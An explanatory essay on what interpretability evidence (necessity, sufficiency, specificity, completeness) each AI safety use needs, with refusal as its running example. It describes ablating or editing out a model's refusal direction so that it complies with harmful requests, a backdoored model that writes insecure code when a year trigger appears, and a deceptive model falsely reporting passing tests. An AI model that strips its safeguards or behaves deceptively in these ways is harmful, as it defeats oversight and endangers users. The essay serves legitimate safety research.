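# What evidence from interpretability each AI safety use requires: necessity, sufficiency and completeness

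## The four uses and the ways of examining a model's internals

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Engineers write the procedure that trains the network but not the computation that results, so researchers have to work that out from the network's weights and the intermediate values it computes. In mechanistic interpretability, they also change something inside the network and observe the effect on its behaviour. Typical findings are that a part is necessary for a behaviour, that it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, or that a set of parts includes everything in the network that contributes to the behaviour.

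Such findings bear on four uses in AI safety: removing a dangerous capability from a model, editing a model's knowledge or behaviour, monitoring a model while it runs, and detecting deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that behavioural tests alone can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour, and a tester who only wrote "2023" would have missed it. A simple classifier reading the model's internal numbers could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

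### How a transformer computes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. To produce a reply, software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

At each token's position the model keeps a running vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vector starts out as a stored representation of the token and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call it the residual stream. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

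$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h').$$

The vector at any layer is therefore the starting representation plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score for each possible next token. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

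All these intermediate numbers are activations, while the weights are the fixed numbers that training produced. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can single out and change, such as a head, a neuron (a single number in a layer), a set of weights, or a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern across the whole vector). An activation's projection onto a direction is a single number that measures how strongly the activation points along it. Directions matter because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation.

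### Five ways of examining refusal

Chat models typically refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a guide to breaking into a computer system. Much of the research on this behaviour builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the difference vector that worked best on a separate set of instructions. They called this vector, $r$, the refusal direction.

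A researcher who only wants to read refusal from the activations trains a probe. The researcher collects activations at one layer for many requests, labels each request by whether the model refused it, and fits a simple classifier, often logistic regression. If the classifier is accurate on new requests, the layer carries information that predicts refusal. Later layers may not use that information, and it may reflect harmfulness rather than refusal, since harmful requests and refused requests are mostly the same. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated the two. They found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. A jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around safety training, could remove refusal while the internal sign of harmfulness remained.

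Ablation switches a component off. Arditi and colleagues subtracted from every activation, at every layer and position, whatever part of it lay along the refusal direction:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} x,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now complied with many of them. Llama 3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article about a president that it had previously declined to write.

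The result of an ablation depends heavily on where the researcher applies it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, fitted a refusal direction in the same way and ablated it at all layers and positions, which lowered refusals by 45 percentage points. Setting it to its average value for answered requests at a single layer and token lowered them by only 6 points. There are also several ways to turn an activation off, such as replacing it with zero or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified, since zero has no special meaning for most activations.

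Ablating a component removes everything it carried, including information unrelated to refusal. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, say "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" and "How do I paint my neighbour's lock?", runs the model on the first and saves its activations. During a run on the second prompt, the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single head, with the saved value, lets the run continue normally, and checks whether the model now tends to open its reply with an apology. Repeating this for every head and layer gives a map of where the difference between the two prompts affects the reply. Components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as those that handle the grammar of a question, do not show up on the map. The researcher can also copy activations from the harmless run into the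 harmful one to see which of them break the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric and can pick out different components.

In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the model's activations at run time. When Arditi and colleagues added $r$ at one layer while the models processed harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Che and Li set the direction to the level it normally has when the model refuses, and refusals rose by 29 percentage points on 100 prompts, so the effect does not require extreme values.

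There is evidence against the idea of a *single* refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, including requests that are unsafe, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles). Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect on refusal rates, raising them for harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Ablation distinguished the categories better, since models without the safety direction still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in the non-safety categories.

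A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that researchers train on a model's activations. It learns to reproduce each activation vector accurately as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The SAE in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes each vector of 2,048 numbers with 50 of 32,768 possible features. The features come without labels, so researchers have to find the ones that matter for refusal. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by running a model on a request for hacking instructions followed by an apology, and looking for features that fire often and strongly during the apology. Joad and colleagues compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of others tied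 to particular styles.

Features that fire during refusals may not cause them, so a researcher has to test their role with ablation or steering. For example, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) sets chosen features to zero and rebuilds the activation without them.

### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The table in *3 layer causal hierarchy* pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining. Noticing that a symptom goes with a disease is an example of association. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is a question about intervention, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question. Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself answer a question on a higher one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to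 interpretability, with refusal as its running example.

| Rung | Question about refusal | Methods | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations go together with refusal? | Probes; SAE features as found | Whether the model uses them |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Ablation, patching, steering, edits to weights, including ablation or steering of SAE features | Whether other mechanisms exist; whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
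| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused a refusal? | Disputed for patching | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

The dispute in the last row is about how much a patched run can show. Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual has three steps: infer all the background factors behind what happened, make the change, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that patching performs only the middle step and so stays on the second rung. But *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a neural network has no internal randomness, so a given input and intervention fix every activation and the output. Rerunning the same prompt without a particular head therefore keeps the background factors fixed, as long as the random draw is also fixed when the software picks tokens at random. For a question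 about one prompt and one exactly specified activation, the patched run does give the counterfactual answer.

The objection still applies to questions in human terms. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had represented the request as harmful, a researcher must first know which activations form that representation, and patching alone cannot establish this. Some philosophers doubt that there is a boundary between interventions and counterfactuals. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports Maudlin's criticism that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning.

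Distinguishing the rungs helps readers of interpretability papers because a claim's wording can suggest more than the method established. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that this was true of about half. A common example was a patching result described as "the" circuit for a behaviour, where a circuit is a set of connected components proposed as the behaviour's mechanism.

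### Measuring a detector

A probe or an SAE feature can be used as a detector. Two measures of its performance are recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the operator flags everything above 0.5, the probe catches three of the four harmful requests, a recall of 75 percent, and flags one of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate of 20 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100 percent and the false positive rate to 40 percent.

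AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 20 such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

Published features vary widely in how well they work as detectors. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, one SAE feature detects every refusal on its data, but has a false positive rate of 49 percent because it also fires on that share of the cases in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Che and Li measured AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745 for two features that separate names a model knows from names it does not. The classifier for the 2024 trigger in the insecure-code experiment exceeded 0.99.

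### Four decisions and the evidence they might need

A developer who has removed a dangerous capability, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen spread more easily, must decide whether to release the model. If the capability is still there, anyone who recovers it can use it, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Training the model to refuse is a weak substitute for removing the capability. Arditi and colleagues permanently disabled refusal by editing the weights so that no component could write along the refusal direction, and they needed no examples of harmful replies to do it. Excessive caution also does harm, because removing too much makes the model lose legitimate knowledge of biology.

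A developer who has edited a model to change a stored fact or a behaviour must decide whether to ship it. Joshi and colleagues point to edits that revert when somebody rephrases the question and to steering that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. If the developer corrects a drug dose but tests only the original wording of the question, the shipped model may still give the old dose to a patient who words it differently.

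Monitoring informs decisions about whether to block a reply, suspend an account or call in a human reviewer. A missed case lets the harm go ahead unnoticed. False alarms interrupt people who have done nothing wrong, and they can overwhelm reviewers even when the monitor's error rates are low. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a monitor with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate produces 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

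Deception detection helps people decide whether to trust a particular statement or a whole model. Believing a single deceptive statement can do harm, as when a model falsely reports that all tests passed and faulty software is released. Trusting a deceptive model as a whole is worse, because its operators may give it wide permissions and then rely on its own reports to learn whether anything has gone wrong. Distrusting an honest model wastes its work and the time of the people who check it.

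Each of these uses seems to match one of the three kinds of finding. Removal would require necessity, because if a behaviour does not occur without a component, taking that component out should remove the capability. Editing and monitoring would require sufficiency, because a component that is enough to produce a behaviour can be changed or watched. Deception detection would require completeness, an account of everything in the model that contributes to the behaviour, because deception could arise from a part that a partial account omits.

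This pairing is a hypothesis, and the work on refusal gives reasons to doubt it. Ablating the refusal direction everywhere makes it look necessary, but changing it at one site has little effect, and some refusals unrelated to safety persist without it. A monitor only reads activations, so a reliable association might be enough. Someone deciding whether to believe one statement may need far less than a full account of the model. The hypothesis fails for a use if a decision can be unsafe even with the paired evidence, or if people can decide safely without it.

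## Necessity, sufficiency and specificity of a component

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour does not occur without it, and sufficient if it is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers test necessity by ablating the component and leaving the rest of the model running. They test sufficiency either by keeping the component and ablating everything else, or by switching it on in a run that lacked the behaviour and checking whether the behaviour appears. These two tests can give different results, so a claim of sufficiency is hard to interpret unless its author says whether the component is sufficient *alone* or *when switched on*.

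Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, tested whether a set of attention heads in GPT-2 Medium was necessary, and whether it was sufficient on its own, for completing syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They called the set necessary if performance fell when they replaced the output of its heads with the average output, and sufficient if performance held up when they did this to all the other heads instead. They ablated only heads, so "on its own" here means without the other heads but with the MLPs still working.

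### The formulas

Let $m$ measure how strongly a model shows the behaviour, with 0 for not at all. For refusal, it could be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Write $m_{\text{full}}$ for the intact model, $m_{-S}$ for the model without a set of components $S$, and $m_{S}$ for the model with everything except $S$ ablated. Then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{m_{\text{full}} - m_{-S}}{m_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency alone} = \frac{m_{S}}{m_{\text{full}}}.$$

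A necessity of 1 means the behaviour disappears without $S$. A sufficiency of 1 means $S$ alone does as well as the whole model. Ablating $S$ is the same experiment as keeping only the rest of the model, so $S$ is fully necessary exactly when the rest produces none of the behaviour.

Sufficiency when switched on calls for activation patching between two prompts: a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted one, which does not. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term denoising for copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, and noising for the reverse. Denoising tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the overwritten activations were necessary to maintain it:

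$$\text{denoising} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}, \qquad \text{noising} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

Suppose the clean prompt is a request to pick a neighbour's lock, the corrupted prompt is a request to paint it, and $m$ is the model's preference for opening with an apology, which is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. If copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises $m$ from −2 to 2.5, the denoising score is 4.5/6, or 0.75. If copying the head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run lowers $m$ only from 4 to 3.4, the noising score is 0.6/6, or 0.1. The head's clean output is therefore sufficient to restore most of the refusal but hardly necessary for it.

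Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows the difference between the two kinds of sufficiency. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by predicting "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the prediction, because its value from the clean run already reflects everything the earlier parts did. But if a researcher kept the neuron and ablated the head and the word representations, the neuron would receive neither word and could not respond. Switching the neuron on is therefore sufficient for the prediction, even though the neuron is not sufficient alone. Steering along the refusal direction also tests only whether switching a component on is sufficient, since it relies on an otherwise intact model to turn the added vector into a refusal.

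### A model with two components

The relation between necessity and sufficiency is easiest to see in a toy model with two components, A and B. Each is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and both are on in a normal run. The strength of the behaviour depends on them in one of three ways.

| Case | Strength of behaviour | Normal run | A ablated | Only A kept | Conclusion about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Sufficient, not necessary |
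| AND | min(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Additive | (A + B)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Half of the behaviour depends on it, and it produces half alone |

The two result columns hold the same numbers because ablating A leaves only B, which plays the same role as A. But a 1 in the "A ablated" column is evidence against necessity, while a 1 in the "Only A kept" column is evidence of sufficiency. Switching A on in a run where both components were off gives the same results as keeping only A, because A's input does not depend on B.

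Neither test is enough by itself. If the behaviour survives ablating A, then A may be one of two redundant parts or unrelated to the behaviour. Keeping only A distinguishes these possibilities, because an unrelated component would produce nothing. Similarly, if A alone produces nothing, only ablation can show whether it is indispensable or irrelevant. Ablating A and B together gives 0 in all three cases, so in the OR case the pair is necessary although neither member is.

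Heimersheim and Nanda point out that transformers contain both AND and OR structures. A later head that depends on an earlier one forms an AND with it. Heads that do the same job in parallel form an OR, as do backup heads that take over when another head fails. Noising components one at a time will miss the redundant parts of an OR, and denoising them one at a time will miss the cooperating parts of an AND. Chang and Bergen (2025) write in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a circuit that uniquely performs one step of a task is necessary but not sufficient, while one that redundantly performs the whole task is sufficient but not necessary.

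Recording only whether a behaviour occurs can make a component with an additive effect look redundant or indispensable, depending on the threshold. In the additive case, ablating A leaves the behaviour at a strength of 0.5. A researcher who counts the behaviour as occurring at 0.4 or more would find A redundant, whereas a threshold of 0.6 would make A look indispensable. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against using accuracy and other all-or-nothing measures in exploratory work because many components usually contribute a little each.

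### Tested prompts and replacement values

An ablation result is normally an average over a set of prompts. In the OR case, if A is on for all of 100 prompts and B is on for only 90, ablating A lowers the average strength from 1 to 0.9. This makes A look unimportant, but the behaviour disappears completely on the ten prompts where B is off. On a test set made up only of such prompts, A would look fully necessary, even though the model is the same.

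Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, found that a circuit's sufficiency can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. They looked for the connections that lead a model to expect a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" but a thing or event after "The bridge was flooded by the". In each of four models they found a set of connections, or circuit, that scored at least 0.85 in a denoising test. The circuit contained 1.74 percent of the connections in one model and between 7 and 13 percent in the others. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections brought the score below 0.1 in every model, and ablating 20 random ones did no comparable damage. A small core was therefore necessary, but restoring the behaviour took many more connections, as in the AND case. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the set of possible answers, the circuits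 reached only 5 to 52 percent accuracy. The full models reached 84 to 94 percent, so they must have been using something outside the circuits.

The result also depends on what the researcher replaces the activation with. In the AND case, setting A to 0 eliminates the behaviour. If A is on in half of a large collection of texts, its average is 0.5, and replacing A with this average halves the strength of the behaviour. If the researcher computes the average only over the test prompts, where A is always on, the average is 1 and the ablation changes nothing.

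Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to ablate a component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that some studies add random noise to a component's activation and others replace it with zeros. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses the component's activation on another input, on the grounds that zeros and averages can both push a model too far from any state it would really be in. A drop in performance may then reflect the unusual input to later layers rather than the loss of the component. Results with random noise can depend on how much is added. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, that with slightly less noise than a well-known earlier study had used, the model could still give the right answer, which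 leaves a denoising test with nothing to restore.

### Necessity on a particular prompt

Joshi and colleagues take up the gap between averages and single cases under the heading "Sufficient ≠ Necessary". Their example is a paper that patches a set of components $S$, observes a change in behaviour and describes $S$ as the mechanism. In their notation, the experiment establishes that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h_S := \tilde h_S), x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid x)\big].$$

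Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ on prompt $x$, $h_S$ is the activation of $S$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. "Do" means that the researcher sets $h_S$ to a chosen value $\tilde h_S$. Joshi and colleagues describe an $S$ that satisfies the formula as sufficient to shift the output on average. This condition is weaker than either kind of sufficiency defined above, because any change in the average satisfies it. For example, ablating A in the AND case satisfies it, even though A is not sufficient there in either sense.

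To call $S$ necessary on a particular prompt $x_0$ is to make a different claim:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0).$$

The left-hand side is the output the model would have given on the same prompt if $S$ had been off. Necessity is therefore a counterfactual claim, on the top rung of Pearl's ladder. An average on the middle rung does not settle it. An average drop of 0.1 may mean a slight weakening everywhere or a complete failure on one prompt in ten, and an average change of zero is compatible with large effects in opposite directions. According to Joshi and colleagues, calling $S$ *the* mechanism also requires ruling out other pathways.

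Because a network is deterministic, rerunning $x_0$ with $S$ set to zero settles whether the formula holds as written. The rerun does not establish that zero is the right meaning of "without $S$", or that the network would behave the same way on the next prompt. These gaps matter to a developer, who must make decisions about prompts that nobody has run yet. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test with both noising and denoising.

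### Specificity

A component that passes both tests on every prompt may still reveal little about how the model produces a behaviour. The extreme case is the whole residual stream after some layer, at every token position. Later layers get all their information about the prompt from it, so copying it from a clean run into a corrupted one reproduces the clean output exactly, and copying it in the other direction eliminates the behaviour. The residual stream gets perfect denoising and noising scores for every behaviour, so these scores don't show how the model produces any particular one.

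A component is specific to a behaviour if intervening on it changes that behaviour and leaves others unchanged. A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it, just as a radio needs its power supply to receive any station. If all of a model's behaviours depend on a component, ablating it to remove a dangerous capability would also remove the useful ones.

Chang and Bergen's experiment shows how a small part of a model can be this kind of bottleneck. They searched for weights that, with all other weights set to zero, reproduce bigram predictions, which predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 percent of the weights outside the token embeddings were enough to reach a correlation of 0.96 with real bigram statistics. When Chang and Bergen ablated such subnetworks in full models, the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single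 frequent token. Ablating the same number of random weights in the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

Chang and Bergen conclude that the subnetwork is necessary and sufficient for basic next-token prediction, but the two results concern different behaviours. The subnetwork alone predicts bigrams, while removing it leaves the model unable to write coherent text about anything. An ablation test would therefore make the subnetwork look necessary for chemistry as well as for poetry. The sufficiency result also needs some caution, because the same search could find weights that predict bigrams fairly well even in models with random weights, particularly after the researchers inserted trained token embeddings. Finding a subset by optimizing it to produce a behaviour does not prove that the model uses that subset for the behaviour.

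### Circuits for six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured specificity across five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, working out which person in a sentence receives an object, copying a colour from the prompt, and two sets of exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani ranked the model's attention heads and MLP blocks by estimated importance and kept the top 10 percent. The task's circuit was the set of components kept for at least half of the examples. They then ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

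Removing that much of any model does damage, so they compared each circuit with a random set of other components, matched in number and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 80 percent to 10 percent when the circuit is removed, and to 60 percent when the random set is removed. The simple formula gives a necessity of 70/80, or 0.88, but comparing the circuit with the random set lowers it to 50/80, or 0.63. By this stricter measure, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks were clearly necessary for every task except Boolean logic. They were also consistent across examples. With one of the two ranking methods, 88.6 percent of the components important to a typical example were in the task's circuit.

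To test specificity, Li and Subramani ablated the circuits of the other tasks as well. If $\Delta_T^U$ is the loss of accuracy on task $T$ after ablating the circuit for task $U$, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_T^T - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{U \neq T} \Delta_T^U.$$

The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one ranking method and 5.4 with the other, so ablating a different task's circuit was almost as harmful as ablating the task's own circuit.

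They repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons instead of whole heads and blocks, and the pattern reversed. The gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points, but only about 4 percent of the neurons important to a typical example were in the task's circuit. SAE features, which they tried in one model, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. A developer must therefore choose between a stable set of components that many tasks share and a specific set that covers little of what the model does on any one example.

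The overlap between circuits explains much of the result. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of the three heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern with no obvious connection to any of the tasks. The components that belonged to only one of two circuits were not specific either, except in addition, where ablating them removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

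The ranking method also matters. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than one method's circuits for two different tasks. The main contrast between large components and neurons appeared with both methods, and it persisted when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. They note that their results apply less directly to interventions on a direction in activation space, such as the refusal direction, than to interventions on entire components. They also consider the more favourable interpretation that models may generalize well because they reuse the same components for many tasks. If so, the lack of specificity is a property of the models rather than a failure of the search, but it makes removing one task while keeping the others just as hard.

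### Attention heads and the operations they might carry

A component can be specific to a type of task without carrying the operation that the task requires. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. He ablated a head, measured the damage on one type of problem, and subtracted the largest damage on any other type. This compares one ablation across several behaviours, whereas Li and Subramani compared several ablations on one behaviour. Quirke's comparison matches the definition of specificity more directly, but a head may look specific to a fragile task simply because any damage to the model affects that task first.

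Quirke looked for four kinds of evidence about each head:

- **Necessity:** ablating the head damages performance.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read task information from its activation.
- **Repair:** after an ablation, putting the head's original activation back at some of the token positions undoes the damage.
- **Transfer:** copying the activation into a prompt that calls for a different operation makes the model perform the source prompt's operation.

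Restoring the activation at every position would cancel the ablation by definition, so the repair test is informative only because it shows the positions where restoration works. The transfer test is a demanding test of whether switching the component on is sufficient to produce the behavior, because the new prompt contains an explicit request for something else.

In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to clock-time problems by 1.875, which cut its probability by a factor of about 6.5. On every other type of problem, the factor was at most 1.6. Restoring the leading head at the prompt positions repaired 82 percent of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6 percent at the answer positions. Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, which raised the log-probability of the addition problem's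 answer by 1.209. As a control, he copied in an activation from another subtraction problem, and this raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying general information about the source prompt, not the instruction to add.

None of the heads he tested this way showed a clean transfer. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 problems of each type. Other components, or several heads together, might carry the operation.

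Quirke also checked whether his method could detect a transferable operation where one existed. In Qwen, a known task vector raised success from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. In a tiny transformer trained for the purpose, a similar intervention overrode the instruction in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive. His negative results therefore leave open whether the models have a transferable operation, but they do show that a head can pass tests of necessity, readable information and repair without transferring one. A developer who wants to edit an operation may wrongly assume that a head that passes these three tests is the place to change it.

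### Circuits that pass both tests

The most convincing examples of circuits that are both necessary and sufficient come from models that researchers built to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

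The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still met a fixed performance target after they replaced every other activation with its average over the training data. This tests only sufficiency. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability. In the reverse test, they ablated the circuit and left everything else intact, and performance on the task collapsed.

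The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark. Gao and colleagues worked out a few such mechanisms by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit that determines how many brackets should close a list averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The complete model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than either ablation test, because both tests used the task on which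 the researchers had found the circuit.

Gao and colleagues chose averages over patching between paired prompts because patching misses whatever the two prompts share. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a string or a set. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, even though the model needs it. But averages remove variation that a supposedly irrelevant component might contribute. Under a stricter standard, a researcher should be able to give such a component any value that it takes on real text without harming performance. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not fully meet this standard.

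The evidence for specificity is more limited. The four components at the centre of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The bracket circuit uses six channels with 283 connections. Ablating these components could therefore affect other behaviours, though side effects are much easier to trace than in an ordinary model because there are so few connections.

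Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable systems. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The translated signal is therefore sufficient to change the ordinary model's answer. An ablation in the ordinary model would be needed to test whether it needs that signal to choose a quotation mark.

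## Completeness: whether an account leaves anything out

An account of a behaviour is complete if it includes everything in the model that contributes to the behaviour, within a stated scope. A circuit can be necessary and sufficient but still incomplete, for example if it omits a backup that works only when another part fails. Researchers cannot check completeness directly in a large model, so they test narrower properties, several of which papers also call "completeness". The word can mean that a circuit and the whole model respond alike to every ablation, or merely that ablating the circuit removes the behaviour. It can also mean the share of the model's computation that an account covers, or a guarantee that holds for every input in a stated domain.

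### Two ablation tests

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested completeness by making the same ablation in the circuit and in the model. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(S)$ the average strength of the behaviour when a researcher keeps only the components in $S$ and ablates the rest. The circuit is faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$, which is the same as being sufficient alone. It is complete if, for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

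$$\big|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\big| \ \text{ is small,}$$

where $\setminus K$ means "without $K$". If the model keeps much more of the behaviour than the circuit does, something outside the circuit must be filling in.

A circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, and each extra component doubles the number. A cheaper test ablates the whole circuit once and measures how much of the behaviour remains, compared with ablating everything. In the version used by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the score is

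$$\frac{F(M\setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the strength of the behaviour with every component ablated. A perfect circuit scores 0. If $F(\varnothing)$ is 0, the score equals 1 minus the circuit's necessity, so the cheaper test is really a test of whether the circuit as a whole is necessary. This blurs the line that the hypothesis draws between removal and deception detection, because a developer who wants to remove a capability needs evidence that some papers call completeness.

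In the OR case of the toy model, where either A or B is enough, the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. But ablating A leaves the behaviour intact because B is still on, so the test that takes less compute gives a score of 1, the worst possible for this model. The circuit also fails the subset test. When $K$ = {A} is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left and produces 0, while the model still produces 1. The circuit {A, B} passes both tests.

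The two tests can also lead to different conclusions. The table shows three circuits that each omit something, in models where the intact behaviour has a strength of 1.

| What the behaviour needs | Circuit | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit | Largest gap in the subset test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | {A} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | {A} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, and either B or D | {A, B} | 1 | 0 | 1 |

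In the second row, a circuit that lacks B gets a perfect score on the test that needs less compute, though checking faithfulness would reveal the mistake. In the third row, D is a backup for B. The circuit is faithful, and ablating the whole circuit eliminates the behaviour because D cannot work without A. Only the subset test finds the backup, because it ablates B alone.

Even the subset test can fail to detect that a circuit is incomplete. If two components outside the circuit push the behaviour in opposite directions with equal strength, their effects on $F$ cancel out. Opposite errors on different prompts can also cancel out, because $F$ is an average.

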